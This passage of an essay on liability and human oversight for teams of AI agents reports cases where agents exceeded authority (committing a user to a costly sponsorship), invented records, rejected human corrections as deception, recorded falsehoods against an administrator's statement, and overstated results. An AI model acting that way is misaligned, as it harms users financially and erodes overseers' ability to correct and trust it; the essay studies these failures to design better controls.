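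Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe based on something the principal said or did. If a client tells a hotel that a travel agent handles all her bookings, but privately limits the agent to $200, a $300 booking may still bind her because the hotel didn't know about the limit. The agent can't create authority just by claiming to have it, much as a coordinator can't raise its own spending limit by writing "the user approved this."

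If the outsider doesn't know that there is a principal, or who it is, the legal agent also becomes a party to the contract. Desai and Riedl explain that this encourages legal agents to tell outsiders whom they represent. An AI agent can't be a party to a contract, so if the hotel agent booked a room without naming the traveller, the hotel would presumably turn to the travel company that runs the agent.

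These distinctions matter in a case that *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) takes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

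Yao argues that a request for meetings doesn't authorise a five-figure commitment. The companies behind the agent may therefore be liable if they let it agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, though Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to make contracts. Yao bases this on a comparison between the agent and an independent contractor, who chooses how to do a job and whose client generally isn't liable for harm caused by the contractor's methods. That comparison is better suited to cases about accidents than to cases about promises. To decide whether Heyneman owed the money, a court would probably first ask whether the businessman had reason to believe that the agent could make commitments for Heyneman. Heyneman's decision to let the agent write from his own email account might count as such a reason.

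### Subagents in law

By default, a legal agent can't hand its job to someone else, but Kolt gives two exceptions. The agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. It may also appoint one in an emergency, when it can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. In either case, the agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

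A traveller who picks a product advertised as a team of agents has probably consented to subagents. A traveller who believes they are dealing with one assistant has less clearly done so. This consent matters most when the coordinator hires another company's agent. A court might well treat all six booking agents as one company's equipment if that company runs them all, but an outside company that supplies the hotel agent looks much more like a subagent in the legal sense.

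Subagents owe duties to the principal as well as to whoever appointed them. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on AI and agency law, points out that the principal's interests come first when they conflict with the appointer's. Suppose the coordinator's company tells the hotel agent to prefer hotels that pay a commission. A human subagent would still have to put the traveller first. But the hotel agent gets all its instructions from the coordinator, so it may never learn that the traveller wanted something else.

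Kolt therefore asks whether AI subagents should report only to the agent that appointed them or also to the person at the top, who usually knows far less about them. The hotel agent could easily have sent the traveller the dates before paying, and the traveller would probably have spotted the mistake.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Under the *Restatement*, only people, organisations and governments can be principals or legal agents. Desai and Riedl argue against extending the rules to software because it can't consent to a relationship and isn't deterred by the threat of losing money or going to prison. They use agency law to identify problems and look to engineering for solutions. For example, a company can punish an employee who conceals a purchase, but with software it can build the purchasing system to report every purchase automatically.

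*Agents Aren't Agents* adds that a legal agent has to put its principal first, but an AI agent follows rules from the companies that trained, host and adapted its model, as well as from its user. Developers' instructions often override the user's for safety. Removing those instructions would make the agent more loyal, but it might also help its user commit crimes. The paper concludes that if anyone is the traveller's legal agent, it is the company that provides the AI agent, and that this company should take full responsibility for what the AI agent does.

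Even this doesn't hold for every agent a traveller might talk to. Alaska Airlines' own AI agent may be helpful and polite to someone who asks it for a flight under $300, but it works for the airline. The paper classes that person at best as an outsider dealing with the airline.

Kolt also uses agency law only as an analogy. He finds that many of its tools mostly deal with people who put themselves first, whereas AI agents often fail because they aren't good enough at the task, and a penalty won't teach a model to copy dates correctly. Kolt also warns that if the law is applied naively, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less, because a principal is less likely to be liable for a legal agent it doesn't control. Kolt would instead ask who was best placed to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

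None of these writers thinks that the hotel agent itself owes the traveller $600. They disagree about how much a court can rely on the rules for human representatives when it judges the companies behind the software. At least one court has been willing to start from those rules. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 let a claim go ahead against a company that sells AI tools for screening job applicants. The claim was that the company itself, not its software, had acted as an employer's agent.

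### A chatbot's promise

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. As Blycha and colleagues note, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which page to trust. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

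The tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said because the airline had put the chatbot in front of its customers. It didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can be a legal agent. This reasoning makes it harder for any company to disown the mistakes of an agent that speaks for it. If the coordinator wrongly tells the traveller that the rooms are refundable, for example, the company behind it would have a hard time blaming the model.

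But the tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings don't bind other courts. The same company also owned both the chatbot and the policy it got wrong. If the coordinator accurately passes on a false statement from another company's hotel agent, the coordinator's company could argue that it was only the messenger. The coordinator sent the wrong dates to the hotel agent, so the traveller never read or relied on them. The traveller would probably have to argue that the company provided a careless service, rather than that it made a misleading statement.

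### Laws written with one system in mind

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm from AI systems. Defendants who developed, modified or used the system can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable, and they can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault.

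The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An employer that books business trips with AI agents can be a deployer, but someone who uses them to book a private holiday isn't. A company that substantially modifies certain systems can take on a provider's duties.

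The Act sets safety duties and fines but leaves compensation mostly to other laws. One of these is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Blycha and colleagues note that, under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective takes account of its ability to go on learning. But the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't get the traveller a refund for two hotel rooms.

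In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that AB 316 and the AI Act both make the outdated assumption that a person authorised one particular AI system and that its developer is easy to identify. While working, a coordinating agent may choose a specialist agent from another company, and that agent may call on a third. No person chose the combination, and the company serving the customer may not know which agents took part. Older rules have the same problem. The law on faulty components, for example, assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts before selling the product.

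Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the excuse when three companies' agents cause harm together. This seems slightly unfair, because all three companies developed or used AI, so presumably none of them can use the excuse. But they can still blame each other, and AB 316 doesn't specify how to divide the fault. A court would have little evidence for doing so without a record of what each agent sent to the next. Srinivasan therefore wants the law to require such records, along with a verifiable link between each agent and its developer.

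One of Srinivasan's proposals for dividing the fault is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. That would help the traveller, who at least knows which company's product they used. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, object that making only the coordinator's side liable gives nobody a reason to improve the subagents. The presumption could avoid this problem if the coordinator's company could recover money from the other companies.

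Courts already have a similar rule. Gabison and Xian explain that when judges can't disentangle who caused what, they may hold each party liable for the whole loss. Suppose the travel company had also received the flight dates and failed to compare them, and a fair division of the $600 loss would be 70% for the coordinator's company and 30% for the travel company. If each owes only its share, the traveller collects $420 from one and $180 from the other, but gets just $420 if the travel company is bankrupt. If each is liable for everything, the traveller can collect the full $600 from the coordinator's company, which then has to try to recover the travel company's $180.

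A stricter rule would make whoever runs the coordinator pay even if they had been careful. Blycha and colleagues describe this as an open legal question and worry that companies would avoid using agents if they couldn't practically manage or insure the risk.

### What a firebreak costs

Tomašev and colleagues would settle more of this in advance, by contract. Each party would answer to the one that hired it. If the hotel agent's subcontractor makes a mistake, the traveller claims from the coordinator's side, which claims from the travel company, which claims from the subcontractor. Claiming this way becomes slow and uncertain in a long chain, so the stopping points Tomašev and colleagues propose also serve as "liability firebreaks". An agent that doesn't stop there to ask for renewed authority takes on full liability for the rest of the chain.

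An agent has no money, so "taking on liability" has to mean that somebody else has promised to pay. That could be an insurer or the company that runs the agent, which might put down a deposit before the work begins. The promise only helps if there is enough money to cover it. If the travel company puts its hotel agent in a subsidiary with $1,000 in the bank, the firebreak will fail once claims exceed that amount. The agent also needs authority to make the promise, or the company may deny that it agreed.

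The traveller would probably pay for the protection indirectly. If one booking in 200 goes wrong and costs $600, covering the losses costs an average of $3 per booking, which the company can add to its fee. That is a small price for protection from a $600 loss. But the company has to estimate its error rate before it can set the price, and a bad estimate could be expensive for a company that makes a million bookings a year.

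The other option, stopping to ask, may put the risk back on the traveller. Suppose the hotel agent stops at a firebreak and messages the traveller: "Two non-refundable rooms, 21 and 22 March, $600. Approve?" A tired traveller might approve without noticing that the dates are wrong, and the company could then argue that the traveller authorised exactly what it bought. The traveller could become the crumple zone, taking the blame for the agents' mistake. An approval should therefore shift liability only if the message made the mistake reasonably easy to see, for example by putting the hotel dates next to the flight dates.

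A firebreak also can't bind anyone who never agreed to it. If the team's emails defame a hotel, the hotel can still sue any of the companies, and the firebreak affects only how those companies split the cost afterwards.

### The two rooms in March

The hotel will probably keep the $600. It received an ordinary booking with valid payment details and had no reason to doubt the dates. The traveller had authorised a hotel purchase. By analogy with apparent authority, the hotel isn't responsible for a mistake inside the team.

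The traveller's best claim is against the company behind the coordinator. It offered the service, its agent changed the dates, and it could have prevented the error with a few lines of code that compared the hotel booking with the plane ticket. It could probably also afford to pay, so it meets both of Kolt's criteria. The travel company has a good defence if its agent received only the wrong dates, but a weaker one if the same message included the flight details.

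If the hotel agent had received the right dates and changed them itself, the travel company would be at fault. Under the rule for subagents, the traveller could still claim from the coordinator's company, which would then have to recover the money from the travel company. That seems right, because the traveller never chose the travel company and may not know its name.

The company's terms of service could change the result. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI providers often use their terms to cap what they owe, send disputes to private arbitration and rule out group lawsuits. Many travellers would give up a $600 claim under such terms, although Moffatt pursued a similar sum and won.

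The case is harder to decide if the traveller caused some of the confusion. Suppose the traveller wrote "12/3", meaning 12 March, and the coordinator booked rooms for 3 December. A human legal agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal meant. If the traveller had already booked a flight for 12 March through the same team, the coordinator had the information it needed to interpret the date correctly, and its company should pay. If the hotel was the traveller's first request, a court might reasonably divide the loss between the traveller and the company.

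## What a person can see, correct and stop

A refund for the two rooms in March doesn't give the traveller and their colleague a bed on the night they arrive. Oversight, a person's ability to see what a group of agents does, correct it and stop it, might have caught the wrong dates before the hotel agent paid. It is natural to expect a single spokesperson to help with this, for roughly the following reasons:

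1. A person has limited attention.
2. One channel takes less attention than several.
3. The channel carries what the person needs in order to oversee the group.
4. So a single spokesperson improves oversight.

There is decent evidence for the first two premises. The third is much less secure.

### How many agents one person can follow

In management, the span of control is the number of subordinates that one person directly supervises. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) measured something similar with robots in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, where people controlled four, eight or twelve robots in a search-and-rescue task. People did best with eight. Their workload rose with every increase in team size, while performance per robot fell. Together with earlier studies, this suggests that one person can directly control about eight to twelve robots.

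The people in that experiment had to steer the robots as well as look for victims. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) found that navigation was the task that limited how many robots a person could handle. It recommended automating navigation and coordination, and leaving people to identify targets. So the limit depends on how much work each machine requires from the person, and someone who only approves bookings may manage to follow more than twelve agents. Chaffey and colleagues proposed their spokesperson for drones partly to get past the same limit, though their experiment didn't test whether it helped. They point out that a person who has to approve every decision slows down the whole team.

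Automation can also leave people less aware of what is going on. In Lewis, Lee and colleagues' *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011), pairs of operators controlled 24 robots. The teams performed better when software planned the robots' paths, but measures of how the operators worked suggested they may have been less aware of the situation. A traveller who reads only the coordinator's messages could lose track of a trip in the same way.

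The evidence on language-model agents is thinner. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running a small software company alone with AI agents. At first, Groth kept several conversations going and copied information between them by hand. From late August 2026, each project had an orchestrator as its one point of contact. During the first month, Groth still often opened the individual agents' conversations because the orchestrators didn't coordinate well enough. The arrangement worked much better after a switch to Claude Opus 5.5.

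One of Groth's products then merged 662 sets of code changes in five days, or one every 3.6 minutes of an eight-hour working day. Groth can't have read them all closely, and a fresh agent reviews each change before it is merged. The account is good evidence that using a single channel saves attention, at least for one experienced developer, but little evidence of whether that developer would notice a serious mistake.

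### How a warning gets lost

Suppose the hotel agent passes the room search to another company's agent, which reads that builders start drilling next to the hotel at six every morning. The search agent has to tell the hotel agent, the hotel agent has to tell the coordinator, and the coordinator has to tell the traveller. If each hand-over keeps the warning with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it reaches the traveller with probability

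P = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

For the warning to survive three hand-overs 90% of the time, each hand-over would have to keep it about 96.5% of the time. Three hand-overs isn't unusual. In Groth's company, the working agent reports to a project orchestrator, which reports to a company-wide orchestrator, which sends Groth a digest every morning. The project orchestrators bring some questions directly to Groth, which shortens the chain.

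A lossy channel also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose one hotel in five has a problem worth mentioning, and the search agent always notices it. If the traveller hears nothing, the chance of a problem is still

(0.2 × 0.488) / (0.2 × 0.488 + 0.8) = 0.109

So hearing nothing lowers the risk only from 20% to about 11%. If the channel lost no messages, hearing nothing would lower the risk to zero.

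The hand-overs probably aren't independent in practice. If all the agents run on one model and have the same instruction to be brief, they may all drop the same 20% of warnings. More warnings would then get through overall, but some kinds, such as vague doubts, might never reach the traveller. Each report may also be shorter than the last, in which case later hand-overs would lose more than earlier ones.

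Kozobarich describes how the AI Village's agents, when they condense their own notes, keep their conclusions but often lose the uncertainty and reasoning behind them. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues with the shorter version. A note such as "I checked the document thoroughly" can remain after any record of what the agent checked is gone. Within a session, agents often catch such errors by looking at their action logs, but after enough summaries they tend to accept the note as true. The agents write these notes for themselves, not for a person, but a coordinator does much the same thing when it shortens five reports into one message.

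A summary can also go wrong at the first step. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces the Village's inflated claims about the charity Heifer to two explicit rejections, which different representatives sent to two agents. Claude Opus 4.1 took its rejection calmly, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity's polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool." A person who heard only from Sonnet 4.5 would have had no reason to doubt this, but hearing from both agents might have led them to ask for the emails.

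Controlled experiments, including those by Kim and colleagues and those in *The Deliberative Illusion*, have mostly measured what agents leave out when they write to one another, rather than how many warnings a coordinator fails to pass on to a person. A builder could measure these lost warnings with fairly little effort by planting known problems in the subagents' material and counting how many appear in the final message.

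The single channel is least useful when the spokesperson itself has made the mistake. Even an honest spokesperson can't report an error it hasn't noticed, and no other agent can report it to the person. In the March booking, the coordinator gave the hotel agent the wrong dates. If the traveller had asked whether everything was in order, the coordinator would probably have said yes, because the hotel agent had booked exactly what it was told to.

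A defender of the single spokesperson can reply that a traveller with six separate feeds may stop keeping up with them and miss the warning. If the traveller notices 95% of what the coordinator writes, the warning about the drilling has a 49% chance of being noticed. Separate feeds are therefore better only if the traveller would notice more than 49% of the warnings in them, which seems likely with six agents but very unlikely with a hundred. So the first two premises support having a spokesperson for large groups, but not making it the only channel.

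### When agents reject a correction

A person who sees a mistake still has to get the agents to accept the correction. According to Kozobarich, the Village's agents usually do, but not always when it contradicts the group's own records. In one incident, the agents invented a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them. They treated their own logs of searching for the document and discussing it as evidence that it was real. In a later history of the Village, one agent wrote with some pride that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements."

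This may be the search for o3's invented list of 93 contacts, though the accounts differ on how long the search took. In AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then tried to recover the contents for two hours a day over four days, while several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 finally tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk. After that, the agents accepted that there was no list.

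The agents had some reason to doubt what people told them. Anyone could write in the group chat at the time, and some visitors used it to distract the agents. An agent that believed every stranger would be easy to mislead, as the false accusation in *Agents of Chaos* showed. But the agents could have checked this correction without trusting anyone, since the file was empty and no one could say where the contacts had come from.

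In the second case, the correction came from an administrator. During the game in which secret saboteurs hid references to eggs, an agent called Claude Code had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. The next day, Kozobarich reports, an administrator told them the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but decided that their vote should stand, and one of them later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues."

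The decision to uphold the vote was less defiant than it sounds, because the administrator had stated a fact rather than given an order. Under the rules in AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026), the majority decided, and an agent that lost a vote was out only for the rest of that day, so there was presumably little left to reverse by the time the administrator spoke. The memory entry is the more serious problem, because it recorded the opposite of what the administrator had said, and later sessions would start from it. The entry could also affect how the agents treat the next breakdown. They had already misread one. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* recounts that technical problems made GPT-5 quiet on the first day of the game, which made the others suspicious, and that they unanimously removed it on the second day, although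 it was never a saboteur.

The agents seem to have followed instructions more readily than they accepted facts. While they were planning the event that the invented contact list was for, the organisers told them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, and o3 immediately chose one. A person who wants to remove a false belief might therefore do better to tell an agent to change the record, for example "Delete the entry about the contact list", than to argue in the chat. These are only a few episodes, and they involved older models.

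Corrections also have to travel back down the chain. If the traveller tells the coordinator that the hotel is booked for the wrong week, the coordinator has to pass this on, and every agent with the old dates in its notes has to replace them. If five agents have the wrong dates and each independently has an 80% chance of updating its notes, the chance that all five end up correct is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If ordinary software kept a single shared record of the trip, and every agent reread it before acting, only that record would need correcting.

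### Whether a stop reaches every agent

Suppose the traveller writes "Stop" to the coordinator while the flight agent is paying for a ticket and the hotel agent is comparing rooms. The traveller is the principal of all six agents, so the instruction should bind them all, but whether it reaches them depends on the software. OpenAI's *Multi agent* describes a system in which the main agent can interrupt its subagents, so a stop sent to the main agent may reach the subagents only if the main agent passes it on. If the traveller shuts down the coordinator instead, the flight and hotel agents might keep running, still able to spend up to their limits, with no agent left that could interrupt them. The traveller also can't count on the other agents to step in, given that the Village's agents never called a vote to replace their relentless trained leader.

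Agents that belong to other companies are harder to stop. The traveller can withdraw the hotel agent's permission to spend, but only the travel company that runs that agent can switch it off. An airline's selling agent never acted for the traveller. The flight agent can tell it that the purchase is cancelled, but if the payment has gone through, the airline's refund rules apply.

A relayed stop needs less checking than a relayed approval. If the coordinator wrongly tells the hotel agent that the traveller wants it to pause, the team usually loses a few minutes, whereas a false report of approval may cost the traveller $740. Subagents can therefore reasonably obey a stop from anyone above them in the chain and confirm it afterwards. However, this gives an attacker an easy way to disrupt bookings, and a pause can be expensive when a fare is about to expire.

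Stopping also differs from undoing. If the flight agent has already paid when the traveller tells the team to stop, cancelling the ticket might mean paying a fee or losing a cheap fare, and the traveller may only have wanted time to think. A better response is to start nothing new, finish recording any payment already under way, and report what the team has bought, what it hasn't, and how long each purchase can be refunded.

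Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists the draft's main requirements for human control. Models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, keep within their authorised scope, leave the traces of their actions visible to human auditors, and stop working when their authorisation expires. Businesses and users can adjust much of a model's behaviour, but they can't switch these requirements off. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), one of the accompanying test scenarios checks whether a model stops a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative.

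The draft also requires models to communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. InfoCom adds that this includes their exchanges with other agents. That would help anyone who has to read a log of what the coordinator told the hotel agent.

These rules apply to each model separately. If every agent in the booking team followed them, each would stop when it received the instruction, but the instruction might still not reach them all. Microsoft seems aware of this gap. In its request for comments, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the company asked, "How do multi-agent scenarios impact things?" It had not trained any models on the draft at publication and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

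Builders can put a stop in the tools so that it works without relying on the models. If the traveller has a stop button that freezes the payment account, no agent can buy anything, even if it hasn't received the stop. Permissions that expire can limit agents the traveller can't reach. Suppose the hotel agent's permission to pay lasts five minutes, and ordinary software renews it for as long as the trip is active. After a stop, the software no longer renews it, so even an agent that has lost contact with everyone can make payments for at most five more minutes. Shorter permissions would stop the agent sooner, but a brief network fault could then interrupt a valid booking. Some tools for placing controls outside the model already exist, such as the specification described in Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026*, which lets developers put controls at critical points in an agent's workflow.

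Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed that year delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

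Holiday bookings aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a team of agents that screens job applicants would normally be covered. A stop button that halted only the team's coordinator is unlikely to bring the whole system to a safe halt. The duty is less clear when the coordinator brings in another company's agent halfway through a task, because that agent may count as a separate system with its own provider.

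### What each remedy costs

A builder can add other ways to see and control what a team does while keeping a single spokesperson for ordinary messages. The table compares five of these, using three mistakes the booking team made: the reviewer's objection that never reached the traveller, the trip that cost $1,620 instead of $1,500, and the rooms for the wrong nights in March.

| Remedy | Main cost | Lost objection | Overspending | Wrong nights |
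|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct channel from subagents | The person's attention | Likely to help | Unlikely, since neither agent knew the total | Helps if the hotel agent sends the dates |
| Complete log | Cheap to keep, slow to read | Usually found afterwards | Usually found afterwards | Usually found afterwards |
| Spot checks | Some reading time | Only if someone checks this trip | Only if someone checks this trip | Only if someone checks this trip |
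| Approval for irreversible acts | Delay and a few questions | Only if the request mentions it | Helps if the request shows the total | Helps if the request shows the dates |
| Required reporting of dissent | Extra text and false alarms | Likely to help | No, since nobody objected | No, since nobody objected |

**Direct channels** work best as a second route for serious warnings. Suppose the search agent can also write to the traveller about the drilling, and the traveller reads and understands 70% of such messages. If the two routes fail independently, the warning gets through about 85% of the time (1 − 0.488 × 0.3), compared with 51% through the coordinator alone. This advantage would shrink if agents used the channel for trivial matters and the traveller stopped reading. A builder could limit each subagent to one direct message per trip or let the traveller mute an agent. Muting helped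 most of the teams in the trivia tournaments. Groth often opened individual conversations with agents, which suggests that people want a direct route when they don't fully trust the coordinator, although Groth used it less as the coordinator improved.

**Complete logs** cost almost nothing to store, and most of the other remedies depend on them. But the AI Village gives reason to doubt that logs help much by themselves. Kozobarich reports that its agents can search the Village's whole history but rarely do, and that during the egg game a timestamped log failed to settle an argument about who had said what. People are unlikely to be more diligent. A traveller won't read six agents' logs before a weekend away, so logs mainly help with finding the cause of a mistake and deciding who should pay for it.

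Anyone who handles many bookings can oversee a coordinator by spot-checking its reports against the logs. If the coordinator leaves out something important in 5% of its reports, an employer who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one case. With 60 reports, the chance is 95%. The employer can then fix the coordinator's instructions or replace it. Spot checks don't help travellers whose trips have already gone wrong, and someone who books two trips a year can't check enough reports to learn much. These figures also hold only if the checker recognises an omission on seeing it, which takes some knowledge of travel.

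**Approval for irreversible acts** is the only one of the five that can stop a bad purchase without anyone in the team noticing a problem first. It needs few interruptions, since an ordinary trip involves perhaps two non-refundable payments. Requiring approval for every step would make the traveller the bottleneck that Chaffey and colleagues warn about. Deciding which acts count is hard. Payments are easy to recognise, but messages can be irreversible too. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, describes an email that an AI Village agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 sent to the software engineer Rob Pike, thanking him for his contributions to computing. Pike was angry, and nobody could unsend the email. The Village's rule requiring approval for first contact guards against such emails.

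With **required reporting of dissent**, the traveller would have learned about the short connection. A builder can have ordinary code attach any unresolved objection to the coordinator's message, in the reviewing agent's own words, so that the coordinator can't drop or soften it. The experiments with panels of AI advisers offer some support, since a single dissenter made people less likely to go along with a wrong majority. But if three reviewing agents each independently raise a groundless objection on 10% of trips, 27% of trips will have at least one false alarm. Asking reviewers to name a source for each objection would probably remove many of these, but it might also exclude a correct objection that an agent can't yet prove.

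For a booking team, requiring approval for irreversible acts seems the best place to start, because it covers the two mistakes that cost money and a payment tool can enforce it. The request has to show the running total and put the hotel dates next to the flight dates. It should also include any unresolved objection, which adds one sentence and lets the traveller see the objection while they can still refuse to pay.
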